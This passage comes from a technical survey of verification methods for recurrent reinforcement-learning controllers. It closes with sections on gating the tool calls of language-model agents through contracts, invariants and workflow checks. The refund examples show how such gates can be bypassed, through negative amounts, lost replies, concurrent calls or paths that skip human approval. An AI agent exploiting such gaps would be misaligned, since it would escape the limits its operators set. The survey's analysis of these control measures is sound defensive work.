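| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing unrolling with a step-by-step encoding. At step 5, this encoding was 111 times as fast as unrolling, and bound propagation made it only another 1.5 times as fast. At step 10, the new method was 3.5 to 4.1 times as fast as the 2023 method for the three angles tested, although Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up at larger time steps as around an order of magnitude. Bound propagation helped most in the first few steps, where it could settle some queries without MILP.

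These results are bounded and cover a very short part of the flight. In the standard version of the game, ten steps last a fifth of a second, while a landing takes hundreds of steps. The property also concerns only the lander's tilt, so proving it doesn't show that the lander comes down safely or between the flags.

### Which questions have an algorithm

Hosseini and colleagues state properties in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. "Always" means at every step from now on, and "eventually" means at some step. They can be nested, so "eventually always upright" requires the pendulum to reach the upright position and stay there, while "always eventually upright" allows it to fall as long as it keeps coming back.

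An algorithm can always decide whether a property over a fixed number of steps holds, provided that linear inequalities and yes-or-no choices can describe the whole system, as they can for ReLU networks. The property reduces to finitely many checks of whether a linear inequality holds after i steps. Each check is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) whose number of variables grows in proportion to i.

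Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every case for unbounded properties. One way to see why is that a real number can store a string of binary digits. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. Halving it and adding 0.5 gives 0.1101, which puts a 1 in front of the stored digits. Doubling 0.625 and dropping the whole part gives 0.01, which removes the first digit. Two such numbers can hold the memory of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. Proving that the system never reaches a certain state can then amount to proving that a program never stops, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

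The environment can do this computation, so the agent doesn't need a memory. Hosseini and Lomuscio cite an earlier proof that unbounded verification is undecidable even for memoryless agents. That proof uses CTL, a logic that can express both what happens in some run and what happens in all runs. For bounded CTL properties, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

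The difficulty with an "always" property is proving it. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, so an exact search that runs long enough will find it. But if the property is true, the search may run forever without finding an invariant.

### The induction step in 2023

The first unbounded procedure tries to prove "always C", where C is a set of safe states of the environment. Hosseini and Lomuscio first compute a set Acts that is meant to contain every action the agent can take, at any step, as long as it has observed only states in C. They then check that

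Env(C, Acts) ⊆ C.

If every state in C leads back into C under every action in Acts, and the initial states are in C, the system is safe forever. The check covers only one step of the environment, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the agent runs.

The check covers every state that satisfies the property C. Suppose C requires the pole to lean by at most 6 degrees. C then includes states in which the pole leans 6 degrees and is falling outwards fast. A moment later, the pole leans further than 6 degrees whatever the agent does, so the check fails for every possible controller, including one that never lets the pole fall that fast.

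The check also ignores which actions the agent takes in which states. It pairs every state in C with every action in Acts, so it includes pushing the wrong way at the edge, even if the real agent never does that. The simplest kind of bridge predicate had the same weakness.

The published algorithm returns "false" when the check fails. Hosseini and Lomuscio claim only that the algorithm is sound, so "false" here means "unknown". Their two-page paper reports no experiments.

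### Growing one set and shrinking another

The 2025 algorithm doesn't assume that C is inductive. It keeps two sets of states, each of which describes the environment and the agents' memory together. I₀ contains only the initial states, including the initial memory, and M₀ contains every state in the model. Starting with t = 1, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute Iₜ, the successors of all states in Iₜ₋₁, and Mₜ, the successors of all states in Mₜ₋₁.
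2. If Iₜ contains an unsafe state, report a violation.
3. If every state in Mₜ₋₁ is safe, report a proof.
4. If Iₜ lies inside the union of I₀, …, Iₜ₋₁, report a proof.
5. Otherwise, increase t by one. At a depth limit chosen by the user, stop and answer "unknown".

The fourth step is the stopping rule Bacci and colleagues used for cruise control. If the sets are exact, their union is the reachable set. In the pole example, this search covers only the speeds that occur in runs from the start, and pairs each state only with the action the network outputs there.

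The third step is the shrinking proof that worked earlier for a network whose memory fades, with the growing sets covering the first steps. The proof requires every state in the model to lead back to safety within a limited number of steps. This is a strong requirement for cart pole, because the pole can fall over.

As published, the algorithm checks for violations only from step 1 onwards, so the initial states need a separate check.

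Both searches can use bound propagation or MILP. With bound propagation, each set is a box, and checking whether one box lies inside another is easy, but the tool has to return "unknown" in the second step instead of reporting a violation. With exact sets, a violation is real, but the fourth step is harder because the tool has to show that every state in Iₜ is also the end of some shorter run, whereas a MILP solver is designed to find a single solution. Exact sets may also never close, even when boxes would. Hosseini and colleagues try bound propagation first in all their experiments and use MILP if it fails.

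### Runs that loop

An "eventually" property needs a different kind of proof. To prove that a pendulum eventually gets upright, one can follow all its runs for k steps and drop each run once the pendulum is upright. If no runs are left, the property holds, even if the pendulum got upright at different steps in different runs.

To refute the property, the 2025 method looks for a lasso, as whiRL 2.0 did for Aurora. A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The whole state has to repeat, including the agent's memory. If the pendulum returns to the same position but the memory has changed, the agent may act differently the second time.

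A loop can't prove an "always" property because it describes only one run. The pole may balance forever in that run but fall from a slightly different starting position or when the environment moves to a different successor state. The table shows what each method can establish about the two basic kinds of property.

| Method | "Always" | "Eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Following runs for k steps | Can refute | Can prove |
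| Searching for a loop | – | Can refute |
| Finding an inductive invariant | Can prove | Can refute |

An invariant refutes "eventually upright" by proving "always not upright".

The loop search, as printed in the paper, can wrongly report a loop. It computes Pₜ, the set of states that runs can reach at step t without having met the goal, and reports a loop if Pₜ shares a state with an earlier set. But the shared state may belong to two different runs. Suppose a counter starts at 0 or 1, goes up by one at each step and has to reach 5. Every run reaches 5, but P₀ contains 0 and 1, and P₁ contains 1 and 2, so the algorithm reports a loop because both sets contain 1.

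The correct test is whether some single run has the same state at step t as at an earlier step. A MILP can express this directly because it has separate variables for each step of a run. The tool may already do this, but the proof in the paper doesn't justify the test that uses sets.

### Cart pole

For the "always" search, Hosseini and colleagues used a pole hinged to a cart. The agent pushes the cart left or right at each step to keep the pole from falling. It observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. A single observation doesn't show which way the pole is moving, but the agent can use its memory to compare observations.

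The property is that the pole's angle never exceeds a limit and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre. Runs start with the cart in the centre and the pole upright. The search had a depth limit of 9 and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. "Growing" and "shrinking" show which search found the invariant.

| Memory units | 4.5 degrees | 6 degrees | 9 degrees | 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
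| 16 | Violated, 2.7 s | Violated, 2.3 s | Violated, 2.0 s | Violated, 2.3 s |
| 32 | Proved, 41.3 s (growing, depth 3) | Timeout | Stopped at depth 8 after 7,571 s, no invariant listed | Timeout |
| 16 and 16 | Proved, 9.8 s (shrinking, depth 1) | Proved, 5.3 s (shrinking, depth 1) | Proved, 9.3 s (shrinking, depth 1) | Proved, 11.7 s (growing, depth 2) |

The proofs would be far more useful than a bounded search of the same depth. In the standard version of the task, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so nine steps cover 0.18 seconds.

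However, the results are inconsistent. A pole that never leans more than 4.5 degrees never leans more than 18 degrees either, so the proof at 4.5 degrees for the agent with 32 units also covers the looser limits in its row. A violation at 9 degrees would contradict that proof. The growing sets don't depend on the angle limit, so if they closed at depth 3 for the strictest limit, they should have closed at the same depth for the others instead of running for hours.

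The invariants found by shrinking are harder to explain. At depth 1, the published algorithm has checked only M₀, so a proof means that every state in the model is safe. But the paper's state space includes cart positions up to 4.8 units from the centre, and the property allows only those within 1 unit. Even if the depth counts one more step, a cart 4 units away can't get back within 1 unit in that time. The experiments may have used a smaller state space than the paper describes.

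The printed property also limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy it. This may be a misprint. The starting angle is probably a misprint too, since the paper gives it as 90 degrees although its angles run from −24 to 24 degrees. Until someone reruns the code, the cart-pole results are weak evidence that the method can prove unbounded safety for a trained recurrent agent.

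### Pendulum

The pendulum experiment tests an "eventually" property, which requires the pendulum's free end to reach a height of at least 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 at some point, where 1 is fully upright. The pendulum starts in an uncertain position, and the agent observes the position of the free end and applies a torque between −2 and 2. Hosseini and colleagues searched up to 20 steps ahead for three agents, one with 10 memory units, one with 20 and one with two layers of 10.

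Bound propagation alone settled none of the 12 cases. For the agent with 20 units, the searches took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds and went 19 or 20 steps deep. For the agent with two layers, the search took 8,626 seconds at the lowest height and timed out at the other three heights. Hosseini and colleagues judge the agent with 10 units to be the worst of the three.

A pendulum that reaches a height of 0.99 has already reached 0.85, so a valid refutation at the lowest height applies to all four heights, as does a proof at the greatest height. Testing those two heights first could save several hours of computation.

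These searches went up to 20 steps ahead, compared with 10 for the lunar lander, but the networks were smaller. At the standard step of 0.05 seconds, 20 steps is about one second of simulated time. An agent that needs several swings to get the pendulum upright may take longer, and the bounded search could then neither prove nor refute the property unless it found a loop.

### Several agents at once

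With several agents, the state includes the environment's state and every agent's memory. The method otherwise stays the same, because the agents' networks together form one network that takes all the observations and outputs all the actions.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a task in which two or four agents have to spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and each network has two recurrent layers of eight units. The agents can start anywhere in a square. The properties concern only the first agent and cover a limited number of steps:

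- Stability: within t steps, the agent reaches a landmark and stays at one for t steps.
- Recurrence: from every moment in the first t steps, the agent is at a landmark again within t steps.

With the formulas as printed, stability holds and recurrence fails for both team sizes. This is impossible because an agent that arrives within t steps and then stays for t steps is at a landmark at some moment in every period that recurrence considers. The paper probably swapped the two formulas, in which case the agent keeps returning to landmarks but doesn't stay. Neither property concerns collisions or requires the other agents to cover the remaining landmarks.

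Verification time grew almost exponentially as the number of steps increased to nine. Each additional agent adds its own memory and ReLU units to every step, so the method can verify a team for fewer steps than a single agent with a network of the same size.

### Proofs about approximate physics

MILP can't encode the sines and cosines in the equations of a pendulum or a pole. Akintunde and colleagues therefore replaced the pendulum's equations with a ReLU network that approximates its motion. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the nonlinear parts of their environments with piecewise-linear functions.

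Both papers point out that such approximations can be made as precise as needed. For angles up to 24 degrees, for example, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of up to 0.012. Using nine straight segments instead reduces the error to less than 0.0005. But more segments require more yes-or-no variables at every step, and some error always remains.

If the model doesn't include this error, a proof covers only the approximate system, and the agent may still be unsafe in the original task or on a real machine. A violation may also exist only in the approximation, but this is easy to check by replaying the run in the original simulator, as with the three pushes on the pendulum. Replaying individual runs can't confirm a proof about all runs.

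The framework offers a solution because it allows an environment to have several successors. If the approximation is never wrong by more than η in one step, the model can include every state within η of the approximate successor. These states always include the original successor, so any proof about the model also holds for the original environment. Neither paper reports doing this, and the larger sets would make proofs harder to find.

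An existing invariant still holds despite the model's error if its margin is large enough. Suppose the approximate model halves a deviation at each step, and the invariant contains all deviations up to 1. Every successor is at most 0.5, so the set remains inductive even if the model is off by up to 0.5 per step. An invariant built from exact reachable sets usually has no margin. I₁ consists exactly of the successors of I₀, so even a tiny error may lead to a state outside the union of these sets, where the proof no longer applies.

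## Finding the hidden states a recurrent controller can reach

Any proof about a recurrent controller depends on which hidden states can occur. An engineer can write down a plausible range for a car's speed, but the numbers in a trained network's memory have no physical meaning. Gated units such as LSTMs keep their hidden values between −1 and 1, which bounds each one but allows many combinations that never occur.

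Suppose a car's controller observes o, the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, which lies between −1 and 1. Two memory units store it:

h₁ = ReLU(o),  h₂ = ReLU(−o).

The memories h₁ and h₂ store how many metres the car is to the right and to the left, so at least one of them is always 0. The smallest box around the reachable values lets both range from 0 to 1, so it includes h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would put the car a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once. If the controller accelerates only when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.5, it never accelerates, because the sum is never more than 1. But a check over the box reports that it can, because the sum is above 1.5 in 12.5% of the box's area.

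In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call a hidden state feasible if a real history of interaction can produce it. They list as an open problem how to describe the feasible states without listing every history or including too many infeasible states. Two methods from 2026 try to do this. One computes exact sets of feasible states for a few steps. The other, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier to recognise feasible states and estimates how often the controller misbehaves in them.

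### Sets with yes-or-no variables

The feasible memories in the car example form two line segments that meet at a corner. An ordinary zonotope can't have this shape, because it always contains the straight line between any two of its points. A hybrid zonotope can, because it adds symbols that take only the values −1 and 1, and equations that link the symbols. For example, let

x = 2b + s,

where b is −1 or 1 and s is anything between −1 and 1. Then x lies between 1 and 3 if b = 1, and between −3 and −1 if b = −1, so one formula describes two separate intervals.

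In *Hybrid zonotopes*, Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021) introduced hybrid zonotopes, a type of set for systems that switch between modes. A hybrid zonotope with N yes-or-no variables can describe up to 2ᴺ pieces. For the systems they study, the number of pieces can grow exponentially while the length of the description grows only linearly. Some combinations of values may describe nothing because they violate the set's equations. In one of their examples, three variables give eight combinations, one of which is empty.

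ReLU networks fit this form well. If a unit's input lies between α < 0 and β > 0, its possible input-output pairs form two segments, a flat one from (α, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (β, β). One binary variable chooses the segment. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) combines these descriptions layer by layer to represent a whole memoryless controller exactly. Each hidden unit adds six continuous variables, one binary variable and five equations. For a vehicle or machine with linear equations of motion, this representation gives the exact set of states that reach a given target in one step.

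For a memoryless controller, repeating that calculation gives the states that reach the target in two steps, three steps and so on. The same method fails for a recurrent controller if the sets include only positions and speeds, not the controller's memory.

### Keeping pairs from the same run

The exact method for recurrent controllers solves this by following every run from its start, where the memory is blank. It describes the possible memories and inputs with the same symbols, so each choice of values gives a memory and an input that come from the same starting state. Storing them as two separate sets would allow a memory from one run to be combined with an input from another. Applying the recurrent layer's weights and ReLU units to the matched pairs gives exactly the memories that can occur at the next step.

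The method also keeps pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is the starting state of the environment and xₜ is its state at step t. These pairs yield two kinds of reachable set:

- For the forward set, restrict x₁ to the permitted starts and read off the possible values of xₜ.
- For the backward set, restrict xₜ to the unsafe region and read off the values of x₁ that lead there.

Suppose that after several steps the state is ReLU(2x₁), where the starting value x₁ is between −1 and 1. Starting values between 0 and 0.5 lead to states between 0 and 1. If states of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the backward set is x₁ from 0.75 to 1, and every starting value in that range leads to an unsafe state.

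This avoids the many copies of the network that unrolling requires, but the description still grows with every step. Each undecided ReLU unit adds four ordinary symbols, one yes-or-no variable and three equations, all of which stay in the description of later states. Checking whether a set touches the unsafe region requires solving a MILP for each step, and the exponential number of pieces may make this slow, as it can with the MILP encodings of recurrent agents.

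### Limiting the number of yes-or-no variables

To contain this growth, the user can limit the number of yes-or-no variables. The method then treats only that many undecided units exactly and encloses each of the others in the triangle used for star sets. A unit with inputs from α to β has a triangle of area −αβ/2, and the method treats the units with the largest triangles exactly. For example, a unit with inputs from −1 to 1 has a triangle of area 0.5, so it takes priority over one with inputs from −0.1 to 2, whose triangle has area 0.1. The method ranks units from all layers and time steps together.

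The relaxed sets always contain the exact ones, so they can still prove safety. Raising the limit never makes them larger, and they become exact once the limit covers every undecided unit. In a test with ten memory units, the computed set at step 5 shrank as the limit rose through five values. The triangle's area is only a rule of thumb, though, since a unit with a large triangle may have little effect on the controller's actions.

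### Two carts and a backward set

The main published example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. The state consists of their positions and speeds, and the controller applies a force to each cart. One recurrent network with four memory units imitates the carts, and another with eight imitates a controller that plans its forces by optimisation. Together, they form a single recurrent network with 12 memory units.

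Each starting position varies by 0.5 and each starting speed by 0.25. The sets run from x₁ to x₅, four steps of 0.1 seconds each. The number of undecided units rises from three at x₂ to five at x₃, six at x₄ and nine at x₅. Nine yes-or-no variables are therefore enough to make every set exact. The researchers also computed looser sets with a limit of two variables. They report no running times.

They then chose a small box of unsafe states and computed its backward set at x₅. This set contained starts from which the carts enter the box, so the example ends with a violation rather than a safety proof. To show the dangerous runs, the researchers computed forward sets from these starts and combined the sets for all five states. The combination can mix states from different runs, so getting a real sequence requires picking a single dangerous start and running the network from it.

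The printed algorithm also applies ReLU to each new state of the carts. This would rule out negative speeds, but the unsafe box requires a negative speed. The experiment probably left out this last ReLU or shifted the numbers.

Proving safety usually takes less computation with forward sets, because they begin with a small set of starting states, which leaves fewer units undecided. A backward calculation often has to consider the whole range of possible states. Zhang and colleagues point out that it has an advantage when violations are rare, since it begins with the unsafe states and finds the few starting states that lead to them.

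### How RNN-ProVe finds feasible memories

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many of the feasible memories in a given situation lead to an undesired action. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has three stages:

1. While the agent trains, record each state of the environment together with the agent's hidden state at that moment.
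2. Train a classifier that takes a state and a hidden state and predicts whether the two can occur together.
3. Fix a state, draw random hidden states from the whole permitted range, and keep those the classifier accepts. Give each one to the agent with the current observation and count how often it chooses the undesired action.

Training involves a lot of exploration, so the recorded memories include the results of poor moves as well as good ones. But the network's weights change during training, so an early version may turn a history into a different memory than the final version does. Unless someone replays the recorded histories through the final network, the recorded memories may include some that it never produces.

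The statistical guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. To be within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, one needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. RNN-ProVe uses this once for the estimate and once for the classifier's error rate on a separate test set. The total margin is the classifier's measured error plus the two sampling margins. Marzari and Marchesini give an example with a margin of 5% and a confidence of 99.9%. A classifier error of 1% leaves 2% for each sampling margin, and each then needs about 10,400 samples.

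### Navigation and box pushing

Marzari and Marchesini tested agents that use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler relatives of LSTM units. In the navigation task, an agent crosses a grid in which about a fifth of the cells contain obstacles. The agent sees only the neighbouring cells, and the undesired action is moving into an obstacle. In the box-pushing task, two agents must push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. The undesired behaviour is failing to push when in position.

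They trained ten sets of agents for each task. The table gives average shares of undesired actions for a million random memories, at a stated confidence of 99%. "No filter" means every random memory counted, feasible or not. The last column gives results for an adapted older method, which computes the share from linear bounds and uses the same classifier.

| Task | Memory units | No filter | RNN-ProVe | Margin | Linear bounds |
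|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.00% | 1.43% in 216 s |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05% | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61% | no result in 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | – | 1.18% | ±1.76% | – |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | – | 1.73% | ±2.12% | – |

On the smallest grid, the agent appears to choose a collision almost a quarter of the time when the estimate uses random memories, but only 1.42% of the time after filtering. Each RNN-ProVe estimate took less than 0.05 seconds, which can't include the time spent training the classifier.

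The agreement with the linear-bound method confirms the sampling but not the filter, because both methods used the same filter. The researchers tested the filter itself only on the smallest grid, where they could determine the feasible memories exactly. The linear-bound method gave 1.44% there with the exact filter and 1.43% with the learned one.

The result for the 8×8 grid is the most useful. The agent always sees any obstacle next to it, so it could avoid every collision without memory. A share of 13% means that many accepted memories override what the agent sees. A map of the grid shows that these failures cluster in particular cells near obstacles, even though the agents earned good rewards in training.

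For the largest grid and both box-pushing tasks, the error margin is larger than the estimated rate. Marzari and Marchesini say the rate on the largest grid is below 1%, but with a margin of 2.61 percentage points, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4%. More samples would narrow the margin only a little, because the classifier's own error accounts for 1.64 of those points.

### What the percentages measure

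The published theorem bounds the undesired feasible memories as a share of all memories in the permitted range, whereas the table gives their share among accepted memories. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted about 11% of the random memories, and 13.37% of those led to the undesired action. As a share of the whole range, that is about 1.5%. The gap between 13.37% and 1.5% is far larger than the stated margin.

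The classifier's error also matters more when the rejected memories are excluded. On the largest grid, the classifier accepted about 12.7% of the random memories. If its 1.64% error rate applied to the random memories and every error were a wrong acceptance, about 13% of the accepted memories would be infeasible. The true share could then differ from 0.79% by much more than the margin.

The estimate also depends on how close a memory must be to a real one for the classifier to accept it. These grids have finitely many observations and actions, so the agent's possible histories can be listed one after another, and the memories they produce take up no volume. A random memory would almost never match one of them exactly, yet the classifier accepts roughly one in eight or nine. The accepted memories can at best be close to real ones.

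RNN-ProVe gives equal weight to equal volumes of memory space, regardless of how often the agent reaches them, so even with a perfect classifier its percentage would not be a collision rate. A region that the agent enters once in a million runs can count for more than a smaller one that it enters in every run. One can estimate how often the agent fails in use by running it and counting failures, which requires no classifier. By the same inequality, about 26,500 independent runs give a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence. RNN-ProVe is more useful for finding situations in which unusual histories might confuse the agent.

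Measuring very rare failures this way takes many samples, because halving the margin requires four times as many. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge this and suggest listing all the histories instead when a task is small.

In box pushing, Marzari and colleagues report the share of cases in which the worse of the two agents fails, but they define the team as failing if either agent does. If the agents each fail in 1.73% of cases and never at the same time, the team fails in 3.46%. They leave open when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee that a team is safe.

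### A bounded proof compared with an estimate

Exact reachable sets can prove safety for every permitted starting state, but in the published example they cover only 0.4 seconds and only the network that imitates the carts.

RNN-ProVe needs no equations for the environment, only the ability to run it, and it handled 32 memory units and two agents. However, it checks only a single action at a fixed observation, not the consequences of that action. It also can't rule out a violation. The classifier may reject a memory state that occurs in use but never occurred in training, and failures in that state are then not counted. This is the same error as checking an induction step over a set that leaves out reachable states.

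Marzari and Marchesini justify estimating the volume of undesired feasible memories by proving that computing it exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A safety proof needs only a simpler set that contains all feasible memories and no undesired ones, not this volume.

### Turning the results into an inductive invariant

Neither method yields an inductive invariant as published. The exact sets could lead to one if they described the environment's state and the memory together. The proof would then be complete once a new set lay inside the union of the earlier ones, as in the growing search that Hosseini and colleagues use. Bird and colleagues note that the complement of a hybrid zonotope is also a hybrid zonotope, so a MILP could check whether the new set contains a state outside the union.

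However, the exact sets may never reach a point where further steps add no new states, and their descriptions get longer at every step. A more practical approach would be to compute a few exact sets, enclose them in a simpler set that keeps the main relations between memory and environment, and check that no single step from inside the simpler set leads outside it.

Backward sets can also yield an inductive invariant. The computation starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state that can reach the set in one step, until nothing new appears. No step from outside the final set can enter it, so the remaining states form an inductive invariant if they include all the starting states. The published backward sets can't be used this way because they contain only starting states with a blank memory. They would have to include states with every possible memory, which would leave many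 more units undecided.

Bird and colleagues write that computing invariant sets requires exact sets or subsets of them. A safety proof requires less, since an inductive invariant may contain unreachable states. A backward set may also be larger than the exact one, because the excess only removes more states from the invariant, which is acceptable as long as the initial states remain in it.

The set of all state and memory pairs that RNN-ProVe's classifier accepts could serve as a candidate invariant. The induction step would require every step from an accepted pair to lead to another accepted pair. Like the check for the docking certificates, this involves one copy of the controller and two of the learned function. High accuracy can't replace this check, because if even 0.03% of steps left the accepted set, independently of each other, about 26% of runs would leave it within 1,000 steps.

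On the 8×8 grid, the candidate would fail before the induction step because it contains memories that lead to collisions. Someone would have to remove these memories and prove that no run reaches them, or retrain the agent until they no longer cause a collision. The verifier would also have to bound the GRU's curved gates. Each counterexample could become a new training example for the classifier.

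## Invariants for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by writing text. A surrounding program reads some of that text as calls to tools, such as a database search or a payment service. It runs each call, adds the result to the text and asks the model to continue. This is a closed loop, but the methods used for small controllers don't carry over to the language model itself:

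- **Size.** The networks in the 2026 competition had at most a thousand units. Even a small language model has billions of weights, and the loop runs the network again for every word or part of a word.
- **Text as state.** The model's memory is the whole conversation so far, which gets longer at every step. A box can enclose all distances between 79 and 100 metres, but no comparable range encloses a set of emails.
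- **No equations.** The environment consists of users, websites and other programs. Nobody can write down a rule for what a customer may reply.

### Leaving the model out of the proof

The alternative is to let the model propose any call at any time, just as a non-deterministic environment may move to any permitted successor. A separate program, the gate, decides which calls run, and the proof concerns only the gate and the data it records. Each tool has a contract, which consists of a precondition and an effect. For a set I of recorded states, the induction step is

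(I(s) ∧ Pre(s, c) ∧ Effect(s, c, s′)) ⇒ I(s′)

for every possible call c. A call that fails its precondition doesn't run, so the state stays where it was. The formula contains no neural network, and an SMT solver can often check it in an instant.

As an illustration, suppose an agent may refund a customer up to 500 euros in total. The state is the total refunded so far, r, which starts at 0. The only tool is refund(x), with this contract:

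- Precondition: x ≥ 0 and r + x ≤ 500.
- Effect: r′ = r + x.

The candidate invariant, 0 ≤ r ≤ 500, holds in the initial state. If r is in this range and the call runs, r′ is at least r, so it isn't negative, and the precondition keeps r′ at or below 500. The total therefore never exceeds the limit, however large or numerous the refunds the model proposes.

The precondition has to include r, because a rule that only limits each refund to 500 would allow a refund of 300 from r = 400, bringing the total to 700. The precondition also needs x ≥ 0. Otherwise, the model could "refund" −400 and then 900. The recorded total would end at 500, but if the payment service ignores negative amounts, the customer would have received 900.

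### When a tool does something else

The proof relies on each tool having exactly the effect its contract specifies. Suppose the payment service sends the money but its reply gets lost. The gate treats the call as failed and leaves r unchanged, and the model tries again.

| Event | Recorded total | Money paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Refund of 300, reply lost | 0 | 300 |
| Refund of 300 again, confirmed | 300 | 600 |

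The recorded total r always satisfies the invariant, but the customer has received 100 euros too much. The system must guarantee p ≤ 500, where p is the money actually paid. Proving this requires the stronger invariant p ≤ r ≤ 500, which relates the recorded total to the amount paid. The lost reply breaks this invariant because p rises and r doesn't.

The gate can restore the proof by adding x to r before it sends the payment and subtracting x only if the service confirms that no money moved. Then p ≤ r holds whether or not the payment succeeds. But an unresolved failure uses up part of the customer's limit.

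If the gate checks two refunds of 300 at the same time, both pass against r = 0, so the gate has to handle calls one at a time. A second tool that pays out store credit without changing r would also break the proof, even if refund(x) works correctly, because the induction step has to hold for every tool.

### Contracts in ToolGate

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, apply contracts to general-purpose tools. Their gate records a list of facts, each with a key, a value and a type, such as a location with the text value "New York". A tool's precondition is a test on these facts. Its postcondition is a test on the facts and the tool's result. When the model asks for a tool, the system works as follows:

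1. A search picks up to ten candidate tools.
2. The gate skips any candidate whose precondition fails.
3. The system fills in the arguments and runs the tool.
4. If the result passes the postcondition, the gate records it. If not, the gate discards the result and tries the next candidate.

In one of their examples, a weather service returns the temperature and conditions for New York but not the humidity, which its postcondition requires. The gate discards the result, and a second service returns all three.

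This procedure is harmless for a weather report but not for a payment. A refund tool might pay the customer and return a receipt with a field missing. The gate would then leave the recorded total unchanged and try another refund tool, which could pay the customer again, as with the lost reply.

The published algorithm also checks the precondition before the arguments exist. The precondition could therefore require r < 500 but not r + x ≤ 500, so with r at 499 the system could still fill in an amount x of 10,000. Liu and colleagues write that preconditions catch invented arguments, such as made-up file names. The printed algorithm could not do this, so their code may differ from it.

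### What ToolGate's theorem establishes

Liu and colleagues state that if every contract is sound and the initial state satisfies an invariant Inv, then every step of every run is safe and every recorded state satisfies Inv. They sketch a proof by induction over the steps of a run. A contract is sound if

(Pre(S) ∧ r = Exec(S) ∧ Post(S, r)) ⇒ GoodState(Update(S, r)),

where S is the recorded state, r is now the tool's result and Update writes the result into the state. GoodState means that the new state is well-typed and consistent, for example that no key appears twice.

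The sketch doesn't establish the claim for an arbitrary Inv, because a sound contract guarantees only GoodState. For example, a refund tool with no precondition can add any amount to the total. The new total is always a valid number, so the contract is sound, but a single refund of 600 breaks the invariant that the total is at most 500. The paper's induction rule avoids this problem only by assuming the induction step, so someone still has to prove, for each tool, that recording its result preserves Inv.

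The claim that every step is safe adds little. The paper defines a step as safe if, whenever the precondition held and the gate accepted the result, the result passed the postcondition and the gate recorded it. Every step meets this definition if the gate follows its own update rule, whatever the tools do. Even a step whose precondition failed would count as safe, because the definition requires nothing in that case.

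The theorem is missing the assumption that every accepted result preserves Inv. With that assumption, Inv holds in every recorded state, whatever the model proposes. Including Inv in the definition of GoodState has the same effect. Liu and colleagues also model a tool as a function that always returns the same result in the same recorded state. Real services don't do this, but the repaired proof still works if it covers every result a tool might return.

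None of these versions guarantees that the recorded facts are true. The first facts come from the user's request, and later ones come from results that passed a test, often only of their format. In the example, a wrong temperature from the weather service would pass the postcondition as long as it was a number.

### ToolGate's experiments

The experiments measure how often agents complete their tasks, not whether an invariant holds. Liu and colleagues tested four language models on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 web services, and on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which uses live servers.

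With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 15 of the 33 tasks on managing code repositories (45.5%), compared with 13 (39.4%) for ToolChain*, the strongest of the five other methods. In financial analysis, the counts were 36 and 34 out of 40. A two-task margin in any one group could easily be due to chance, although ToolGate also led in the other groups and with the other models on MCP-Universe.

Removing parts of the gate gives clearer evidence that the checks help. The table shows GPT-5.2's average success rate across the three MCP-Universe groups.

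| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

On MCP-Universe, the gate rejected 29.4% of tool calls, 17.6% for failing a precondition and 11.8% for failing a postcondition. More than half of the postcondition failures were empty results, which an agent might otherwise treat as progress. These figures support using contracts to catch errors early. A safety proof would depend on the contracts being accurate, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often a contract misdescribed its tool.

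### Checking every path through a workflow

A gate can also restrict the order of an agent's actions. Frameworks such as LangGraph let developers arrange an agent as a graph, in which each node is a call to the language model or a tool, a choice between branches, or a request for human approval. The model may choose a branch, but only from the edges in the graph.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four frameworks and checks them before the agent runs. To check that a person approves every refund, for example, it deletes all the human-approval nodes and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the refund tool, some path avoids approval, and *Agentproof* reports that path.

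Checking a rule about the order of events requires remembering earlier events. Agentproof therefore turns each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as events occur and has one state for "violated". It then searches pairs of a graph node and an automaton state. Because there are finitely many pairs, the search can find exactly which ones are reachable. If none of the reachable pairs is a violation, they form an inductive invariant. The search follows every branch, including branches the model would never take, so it may raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

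They tested the tool on 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each:

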